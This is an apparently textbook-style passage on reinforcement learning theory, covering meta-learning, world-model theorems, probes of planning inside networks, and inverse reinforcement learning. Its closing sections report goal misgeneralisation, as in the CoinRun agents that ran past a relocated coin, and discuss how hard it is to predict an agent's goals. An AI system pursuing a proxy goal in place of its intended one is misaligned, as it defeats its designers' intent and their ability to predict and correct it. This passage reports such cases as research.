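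The model that picked a box at random and predicted that the prize would be there was wrong to treat its own choice as evidence. Two copies of one program, however, do tend to choose alike, so one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. Neither choice causes the other, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should act on such a correlation.

### Learning how to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning can also train an agent to behave approximately like a Bayes-adaptive planner. The agent is a network with memory that trains on many tasks drawn at random from a distribution. At each step, it receives its last action and reward as well as the new observation. Its memory persists across attempts at the same task and resets when a new task begins. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward over all attempts at a task.

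The network starts without enough information to identify its task, so it gets the most reward by gathering information early, keeping it in memory and using it later. After training, engineers can freeze the parameters, and the network still adapts through changes in its activations. Two teams, led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang, introduced this method in 2016.

Suppose each training task is a slot machine like the one above, with four pulls and a new probability for arm B. The highest possible average is 2.433, and reaching it requires trying B first and switching to A after an initial loss. A network that trains well enough will therefore do this without being programmed with Bayes' rule. The distribution of training tasks serves as the prior. With only three pulls per machine, the network should learn to stay with A.

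In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind tested how close such networks come to Bayes-optimal behavior. They trained recurrent networks on prediction tasks and slot-machine problems simple enough for the optimal solution to be known. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and their internal states corresponded closely to those of the optimal agents. This is good evidence for small problems, but larger ones usually have no known optimal agent to compare with.

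Meta-training also poses an exploration problem, because the network must learn that gathering information is useful. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this with a reward bonus for reaching new combinations of state and belief. It computes the bonus using VariBAD, a method that represents the belief as an explicit list of numbers instead of leaving it implicit in the network's activations.

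DeepMind's AdA, from January 2023, is a transformer-based agent trained by large-scale meta-reinforcement learning in a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of possible tasks. In many tasks, the agent had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as which two objects combine to make a third. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. On new, hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did, with its parameters frozen. These tasks were set in the same simulated world as the training tasks and used the same kinds of rules.

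Researchers now often call this ability in-context reinforcement learning. A transformer can also acquire it from recordings of other agents learning, an approach that Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. If the recorded agents improve from one episode to the next, a model that predicts their actions has to predict the improvement too. In 2025 Andrey Polubarov and colleagues used this approach to train one transformer, Vintix, on 87 tasks from four domains, mostly robot control. It corrected itself over repeated attempts at familiar tasks and moderate variations of them, but entirely new tasks were much harder. Language models show a related ability in unfamiliar games.

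*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines these results with the theory of AIXI. It describes meta-learning as amortised inference, in which training does the demanding Bayesian calculation in advance, and argues that there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle between current methods and superintelligence. This argument has limited practical implications, because the theory assumes unlimited computation and meta-learning approaches the Bayesian ideal only for the tasks used in training. For example, training a network on slot machines with fixed probabilities does not teach it to detect that an arm pays on every second pull.

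### When only the rewards change

Sometimes the environment stays the same and only the rewards change, as when the parcel at the junction became worthless. Successor features let an agent with stored values adjust to such a change almost as quickly as a planner. André Barreto and colleagues gave them their present form in 2017, extending an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993.

The method describes each step by a list of features φ, such as "picked up a parcel" and "picked up a toolbox", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with weights w. The agent learns how much of each feature to expect in the future, with the usual discount:

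ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

At the junction, with a discount factor of 0.9, turning left has the successor features (0.9, 0) and turning right has (0, 0.9). With weights of 10 for the parcel and 6 for the toolbox, the two turns are worth 9 and 5.4, as before. If the parcel's weight drops to 0, the turns are worth 0 and 5.4, and the robot turns right on its next trip.

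However, successor features are specific to one policy. Suppose a lamp is in a cupboard beyond the parcel, and the robot has always stopped at the parcel. Its features for turning left include no lamps, so it would still turn right if the lamp became worth 100. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored features are accurate, the robot does at least as well on the new reward as it would by following any one stored policy, but it can still miss a plan that none of them resembles.

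The method also fails if someone blocks a corridor, because the features record where the old routes led. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in the transitions between states.

### Exploring before there is a task

A robot may have time to explore before anyone gives it a task. To explore optimally, it would need a prior over the tasks it might be given. The usual substitute is intrinsic motivation, a reward the agent computes for itself from something like surprise or novelty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines this reward as a function of the agent's current belief about the environment's dynamics.

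An agent that receives intrinsic reward for every wrong prediction could keep watching a screen of random static indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict it. Rewarding disagreement within an ensemble of models is safer in principle, because with enough data the models' predictions converge even though the static remains unpredictable.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards to see which ones lead an agent to collect the best experience for learning a world model. It divides them into three families. The curiosity family rewards the agent for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. The entropy family rewards it for visiting situations that are rare in its past experience. The competency family, which includes empowerment, rewards it for being able to bring about reliably different outcomes.

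All the agents used variants of Dreamer, and the intrinsic reward influenced the world model only through the data the agent collected. The researchers then trained a policy for a specific task inside the finished model and tested it before it had practiced that task outside the model. On 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, where the agents sensed their own joints, many of the intrinsic rewards led to policies as good as those of agents trained on the task's reward throughout. In Craftax Classic, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the best policy reached only 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task's reward. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall. Competency rewards did poorly when agents learned from images, perhaps because they depend on estimates that are hard to make from such large inputs.

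Simple rewards often did as well as elaborate ones. Plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, while a version with specially trained features gave 12.8%. Adding a second kind of memory did help. Never Give Up multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, so going straight back to a place brings little reward even if the place is rare overall. It averaged 23.8%, against 20.1% for lifetime novelty alone. Proto-RL, an entropy method, averaged 25.8%, so the best method did not always come from the best family.

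Keller and colleagues also let the agents practise on the task. In Craftax, after 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had first explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it used more experience in total for a single task. If the saving were similar on other tasks, exploring first would use less experience in total from the second task onwards. The benefit would come sooner if each step of practice took more effort than a step of free exploration, as it does when a person has to judge each result.

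Longer training in imagination, inside the frozen world model, sometimes slowed later learning. When agents learned to walk from camera images, it improved both their first attempt and their later learning. In Craftax, however, increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempt but slowed later learning, and 500,000 updates slowed it further without improving the first attempt. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model represented familiar situations accurately but what came next in the game poorly, so the policy became fixed in the behavior it had already learned. The policy network may also have become less able to learn.

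### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Researchers call this second possibility, in which a network gets worse at learning new tasks, loss of plasticity. It differs from the better-known problem of forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at old ones.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of photograph. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. They found a similar decline in a simulated walking robot when they kept changing the friction of the ground.

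A network can become less able to learn new tasks when some of its units stop responding. Many networks use units that compute max(0, wx + b), where x is the input. If x lies between 0 and 1, w is 2 and b has drifted to −3, the output is 0 for every input. The gradient is also 0, so ordinary training can't reactivate the unit. Weights can also grow so large that a normal update hardly changes what the network does, and many units can end up computing nearly the same thing.

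Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random input weights. Their output weights start at 0, so the replacement doesn't immediately disturb the network's behaviour. Other remedies keep the weights small, normalise the activations in each layer, or reset the last layers from time to time and retrain them on stored experience. These often work well, especially in combination, but none has proved best in every setting. Resetting, for example, requires an agent to store a lot of past experience, and the agent performs badly for a while after each reset.

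A meta-trained agent with frozen parameters avoids the problem because it adapts only through its memory. But it can adapt only in ways its training prepared it for, and it loses whatever no longer fits in its memory.

### Learning that never finishes

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that the field's view of learning encourages such difficulties. One dogma is modelling environments in detail while having no standard model of an agent. Another is assuming that learning means finding a solution. In the typical study, an agent learns a game such as backgammon until it plays well enough, and then it can stop. This picture is natural because every MDP has an optimal policy. Abel and colleagues suggest treating learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without any endpoint. They leave open how to evaluate such an agent when there is no optimal solution to compare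 it with, and whether standard measures such as regret would still apply.

Endless adaptation fits the older view mathematically, because the prior of a Bayes-adaptive MDP can include the ways the rules might change. The optimal policy is then a fixed solution to a larger problem, and an agent following it keeps learning for as long as it runs. This requires a prior that anticipates the changes and an agent with enough capacity to compute the policy.

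An agent with little capacity may do better by tracking its surroundings than by looking for a final answer. Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 0.5 on average, while the other alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 every thousand pulls. An agent that stores only a long-run average for each arm concludes that both pay about 0.5, and it earns 0.5. Another agent also stores one number per arm, but uses a recent average, which never settles on a value. It can therefore use the second arm while it is good and leave it when it turns bad. This agent earns nearly 0.7, minus what it loses by occasionally checking whether the second arm has improved.

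Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that every real agent is in this position because it is part of its world. They model the world as a computation like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. An agent is a finite region of the grid, so however much it grows, the world is still larger. They prove that, from the agent's point of view, the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states.

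They also propose an objective called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction errors are if it keeps learning than if it stops. By this measure, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result depends heavily on the objective, which rewards an agent for continuing to find new things to learn. It doesn't show that a robot that only has to deliver parcels must keep learning for ever in a building that has stopped changing.

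Their experiments are more directly relevant to plasticity. Deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained it better as they grew. This suggests that the problem remained open at the end of 2025, at least in this setting. Linear networks are not a general solution, because they can represent only linear functions, however many layers they have.

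Hamidi and Deacon object that Abel and colleagues recommend adaptation without defining it. They argue that biological adaptation combines two processes. One improves performance at a known objective, as reinforcement learning does. The other produces variety without an objective, as when organisms move into new niches to escape competition, change the environments they live in, or survive merely by being good enough. The second process matters most for changes nobody foresaw, to which a Bayesian prior may assign zero probability.

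Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best solution found in each of many niches. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used one to build a collection of thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. When they damaged one of the real robot's legs, it tried gaits from the collection and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked. The robot had no information about what was broken, and the researchers had not planned for that particular damage. But they had chosen in advance to sort gaits by how long each leg touches the ground, so the collection contained ways of walking that put little weight on any given leg. If they had sorted the gaits by something less relevant, such as the height of the robot's body, the collection might have been just as varied but much less useful.

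## Whether capable agents must contain a world model

A model-free agent isn't trained to learn transition probabilities, but its policy may still end up containing them. Brooks held that a robot could do without a model of the world. In cybernetics, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) seemed to imply the opposite, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem establishes much less. Under its assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, but that policy could take the same action in every state. The paper also proves a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals.

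### The agent and its goals

The theorem applies to an MDP without rewards. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can observe the state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the agent can always recover from a mistake.

A simple goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal lists several conditions in order, and its depth is the number of conditions. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

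The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy with a maximum failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

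### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that when a robot presses the call button of an unreliable lift, the lift comes with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks the robot either to flash a red light and then have the lift come at most k times in ten presses, or to flash a blue light and then have it come more than k times. The robot can't influence the lift, so it can do well only by choosing the likelier alternative at the start.

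| k | Chance of success after red (at most k) | Chance of success after blue (more than k) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 7, so the observer can estimate the probability as 7/10 without opening up the robot or watching it press the button. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse colour whenever that colour's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

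Repeating the procedure for each state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The depth n is twice the number of presses plus one, because the robot must flash a light once and then, for each press, return to the button and get the required result. With 25 presses, n is 51. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take a depth of more than 5,500. For any fixed δ below 1, the bound approaches 0 as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same for very deep goals. For instance, if δ is 0.9 and P is still 0.5, the bound falls to 0.1 at a depth of 501.

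Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, or roughly twice P. The agent may then treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's condition.

The lift goal resembles a bet on a frequency, so an agent that wins such bets at every threshold unsurprisingly has information about that frequency. Household goals such as fetching a cup seldom take this form, so a robot could be good at hundreds of them without meeting the theorem's condition. However, the proof uses only a small set of these bet-like goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough. How far the theorem applies to real agents depends on which sets are enough.

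### Why looking one step ahead needs no model

An agent whose goals concern only the next state needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. Suppose a robot must be in the lobby at the next step. Turning left is optimal if it works 90% of the time and turning right works 10%, but also if the figures are 31% and 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, puts no limits on any single transition probability. An observer can learn more from the lift goals by varying k and seeing where the robot's choice changes.

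### An experiment with imperfect agents

Real agents rarely fail at the same rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on recordings of random actions, and agents trained on longer recordings learned to achieve deeper goals.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its maximum failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. Good average performance may therefore be enough for a world model to be recovered from an agent, though the evidence comes from one small environment.

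The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would also meet the condition, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it, but the table would never predict anything or compare two futures. The method can also miss knowledge, because the observer sees only the agent's choices, and an agent that understands its world but plans badly will choose poorly.

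Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be general without a world model, and that engineers should therefore build explicit world models. But the argument for scaling up a policy instead relies on the same theorem, so the theorem can't show which approach is better.

### Hidden states

The original proof requires a deterministic agent that can see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. If the agent may act at random, its failure rate must be below 0.5, because a robot that picks red or blue by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.105 for 25 presses, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1.

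The same bound holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks identical. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state and have no deadline. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually press the lift button ten times, so it needs knowledge only to decide which light to flash. It may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, since wandering would no longer be the best policy.

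In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent which is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. They assume that the environment restarts after each episode, which lets an observer recover this model by recreating a history and querying the agent about it repeatedly. Recreating the history exactly can take a very large number of attempts. Accepting any history that leads to nearly the same belief state reduces that number exponentially and adds only a small error.

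*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's average failure rate is low. The agent bets on tests like those in predictive state representations, such as whether the next report will be "A" if the robot looks. A single bet shows only whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K lotteries with evenly spaced chances. If the average failure rate is δ, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and a failure rate of 1%, this bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of at most 0.15.

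Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs a memory. Suppose the parcel robot has received the reports A, A on one run and B, B, B, A on another. Both histories end in "A", but the next report will be "A" with probability 76.5% on the first run and only 23.5% on the second. A robot that remembers only the latest report must bet the same way on both runs, so it is right half the time on average. Keeping a belief state raises this to 76.5%. An agent that fails rarely enough on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. This is a reason to expect the belief-like hidden states that Lambrechts and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

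### Models that are accurate in parts

A fixed limit on the failure rate for all deep goals is hard to meet, because small shortfalls on each part of a goal compound, as prediction errors do in a long rollout. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the policy fails more often than that.

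They propose checking one transition at a time. An agent that shops online, for example, may need an accurate model of what happens when it logs in but not of most other pages. Their test uses goals whose highest possible success rate depends on a single transition probability. In the lift example, the agent chooses between getting the lift to come exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. With 25 presses, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their error bound is about 0.055, roughly half the original bound. But 0.031 of that comes from the failure rate, and more presses won't reduce that part.

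The test also takes the true transition probability as an input. It can confirm that an agent's choices fit a probability the tester already knows, which is useful in a simulator, but it can't show that an agent knows a probability the tester hasn't measured.

An agent may also use only some of the actions available to it. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent plans well over a limited set of useful actions, its policy encodes a partial model that covers those actions. A partial model is closer to what one would expect of a household robot, which doesn't need to predict the results of actions it has no use for, such as driving into a wall.

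### Adapting to a changed environment

All these results concern new goals in an environment that stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), considers changes to the environment itself. It proves that an agent which makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of which variables influence which. The proof assumes that the agent receives a description of each change, and that its decision affects its reward but not the other variables. The method is to vary the change gradually and find where the agent's decision switches, much as the observer of the lift robot varies k.

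Adapting to changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose that on one morning in ten the lift has no power and its warning light is on, and on all other mornings the power is on and the light is off. A power cut may be switching on the light, or a short circuit in the light may be cutting the power. Both explanations give the same transition probabilities, so the robot can pursue any goal in the unchanged building without knowing which is true.

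Then an engineer removes the light. If power cuts were switching it on, the lift will still fail one morning in ten, but if the light was causing the power cuts, the lift will now always work. A robot choosing between the lift and a slow ramp needs to know which explanation is right, and it can't tell from its old transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues use a general form of this argument to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

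Questions about what would have happened require still more. Suppose a lift has two call buttons, each of which works half the time, and the lift comes when the robot presses the left one. The right one would also have worked if a hidden coin toss decides each time whether the lift is running at all, but not if the toss decides which button is connected. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to prove that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities isn't, in general, enough to answer such questions.

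### Plans and boards inside networks

Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from inside the agent. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model-free agent with a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. The agent solved more puzzles when it was given extra time to compute before its first move, as a planner would.

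In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square of the puzzle, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a route, which became more accurate as the network went on computing. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by editing the activations to represent it, which is good evidence that the represented plan guides the agent's actions.

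The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't predict this result, because some Sokoban states can't be reached from others (a box pushed into a corner stays there) and the agent trained on only one kind of goal. Planning emerged anyway, probably because looking ahead helps in a puzzle where many mistakes can't be undone.

In the best-known example of a network learning to represent a board, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer in 2022 on records of Othello games. They trained it to predict legal moves rather than to win, and didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Small neural networks used as probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error of about 2%. When the researchers edited the represented board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Simpler linear probes did poorly, but in 2023 Neel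 Nanda and colleagues found that they also worked well if they classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A representation of the board is less than a world model in the sense of a transition function, because it describes the current state but not how each move will change it. Richens and colleagues also warn that when a researcher trains a probe on labelled boards, it can be unclear how much of the board is represented in the network and how much is computed by the probe. The edits reduce this worry, because the probe plays no part in choosing the network's next move.

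### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Other experiments suggest that a network can predict very well and still have a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible, and they usually found a valid route. The researchers then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same crossing as equivalent, as they should, because the same turns are possible after either route. The models often failed this test, and the street maps reconstructed from their output included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced detours on a model trained on shortest routes, its success rate fell sharply.

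In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law of gravitation describes the true forces, but the formulas they found were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

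The taxi result is compatible with the theorem because the model doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The model predicts turns on ordinary routes, whereas the theorem requires an agent to succeed at every goal up to a certain depth, including reaching unusual places by unusual routes. A model that gets lost after a detour would fail many of these goals. The accuracy of single predictions is also a weak test of a world model, as it is for agents that look one step ahead. In Connect Four, a player may drop a piece into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random without checking the board will make legal moves for most of the game.

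The training data matter as well. Shortest routes reflect drivers' choices as much as the layout of the streets, so training on them favours what Baltieri and colleagues call a joint model, which may work only while everyone behaves as usual. Vafa and colleagues found that taxi models trained on random walks handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes. An Othello model trained on randomly generated games also did well on their tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did badly. Li and colleagues had likewise recovered the board most clearly from a model trained on random games, and the agents in the experiment with 20 states also learned from random actions.

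Unlike in the taxi example, the model's predictions about the planets may have been right. A network can predict a planet's next position, which is a transition, without representing gravity, just as Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. The theorem guarantees at most an accurate transition function for the environment in which the agent is competent. A law of gravitation also covers solar systems with different masses and distances, but a network that has to handle only one family of orbits may not need it.

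## Inferring the goal of a trained agent

An observer who recovered an agent's entire world model still wouldn't know the agent's goal. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for this in 2000.

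Bayesian inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to the problem. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, gives each a prior probability, and works out how an agent with each goal would probably act. The usual choice is the soft-optimal policy from planning as inference, proportional to exp(value/temperature), which allows for mistakes. If π_g is this policy for goal g, then

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × π_g(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_g(aₙ | sₙ)

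Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a long corridor, with a parcel at the left end and a toolbox at the right end, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the trip, so its value is 2 lower than that of a step in the right direction. At a temperature of 1, a robot whose goal is the parcel steps left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and one whose goal is the toolbox steps left with probability 0.12. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds that the goal is the parcel by e², or about 7.4. If both goals start out equally likely, the probability that the goal is the parcel is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. An observer who assumes a temperature of 4 expects more mistakes and learns less from the same steps, so the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.73.

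Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum compared such models with human judgement in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They showed people an animation of a simple figure moving around obstacles towards one of three possible goals, stopped it partway, and asked how likely each goal was. A model that assumed a single fixed goal correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.82, while a model in which the figure could change its goal along the way correlated at about 0.97.

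Suppose the robot in the corridor takes five steps left and then three steps right. A model with a fixed goal only counts the steps, so it still gives the parcel a 98% probability. If the model allows a 10% chance that the goal changes before each new step, the probability falls to about 3%, which is closer to what a person watching would conclude. The high correlation is good evidence about how people attribute goals, but it doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

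### Many goals behind one behaviour

Behaviour in one environment almost never determines a unique reward. If every reward is 0, every policy is optimal, so this reward is consistent with anything an agent does. At the junction with the parcel and the toolbox, an optimal robot turns left whether the parcel is worth slightly more than the toolbox or a thousand times more. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled. But a reward for reaching the parcel and a reward for reaching the room with the lamp on lead to the same behaviour only while the parcel is in that room.

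Mistakes make the ambiguity worse because different combinations of goal and planning error can explain the same behavior. If the parcel is worth 10, the toolbox is worth 6 and the temperature is 4, the robot turns left 73% of the time. It turns left equally often if the toolbox is worth 9 and the temperature is 1. The first robot has a clear preference but often fails to act on it, while the second acts on its preferences more reliably but only slightly prefers the parcel.

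In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) generalised this argument. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, meaning any rule for turning rewards into policies, so every policy has at least three absurd explanations.

| Explanation | What the planner does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Picks the best action | 1 for doing whatever the agent does |
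| Perfectly irrational | Picks the worst action | −1 for doing whatever the agent does |
| Indifferent | Follows the agent's policy regardless of the reward | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because those are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. A realistic account of a person, with specific desires and biases, is probably more complicated. The observer therefore needs assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone, such as which actions count as mistakes. People share many of these assumptions about one another, but it is less clear which ones suit a neural network.

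### Watching in several environments

Changing the environment can rule out some goals. Suppose an observer moves the parcel further away, one step at a time, until the robot prefers the toolbox. If the robot still chooses the parcel when it is four steps further away than the toolbox but not when it is five, and the robot's discount factor is 0.9, the parcel must be worth between 1.52 and 1.69 times as much as the toolbox. The parcel is actually worth 10 and the toolbox 6, a ratio of 1.67. But if the observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.8, they will infer a ratio between 2.44 and 3.05 from the same choices.

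In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who can design environments may, in principle, identify an agent's reward. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues list the strong assumptions behind such results. The agent must see the full state, act optimally and generalise perfectly to each new environment. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

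An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because the observer is also uncertain about its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much uncertainty remains. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar environment.

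In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. All of these patients recover under treatment 1, and half of them recover under treatment 0. The hospital then begins giving everyone a second drug that sets their blood pressure to this level. Nothing changes for the patients who already had it, so they still add 20 percentage points to treatment 1's advantage in the overall recovery rate. No one has seen the other 60% of patients at this level, so the AI could believe that they add up to 60 points to that advantage or subtract up to 60 from it. Overall, it may believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 points or worse by as much as 40, and an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

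With two possible outcomes and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment d* in favour of d only if

P(level and recovery | d) + P(level and no recovery | d*) > 1

In the example, with treatment 1 as d, the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The condition can hold only if more than half the patients already have the blood pressure that the new drug will produce. Watching the AI in several environments, each with some of the relevant variables fixed by experiment, gives tighter limits. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

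Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for recovery. If the proxy counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the range of possible advantages for treatment 1 widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to recovery, the advantage can be anything from −1 to 1. These are worst-case limits, since they allow every causal model that fits the data. Knowing something about the model's causal structure can narrow them. A network biased towards simple explanations might also be more predictable in practice, but the observer would have to establish that separately.

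### The agent that ignored the coin

Goal misgeneralisation happens when training leaves this ambiguity unresolved and the environment then changes. The best-known case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level.

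When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the dangers. The designers had specified the reward correctly, unlike in the corridor example, where a badly chosen bonus kept the robot stepping back and forth. But going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and it was apparently easier to learn.

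When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more variation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level. But a small amount of variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before agents stopped using the corner as a guide.

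Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent running through a level will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.1% of coins after the coins had been moved. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, and the small difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. An agent trained by another method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation and collected 65.4% of coins overall.

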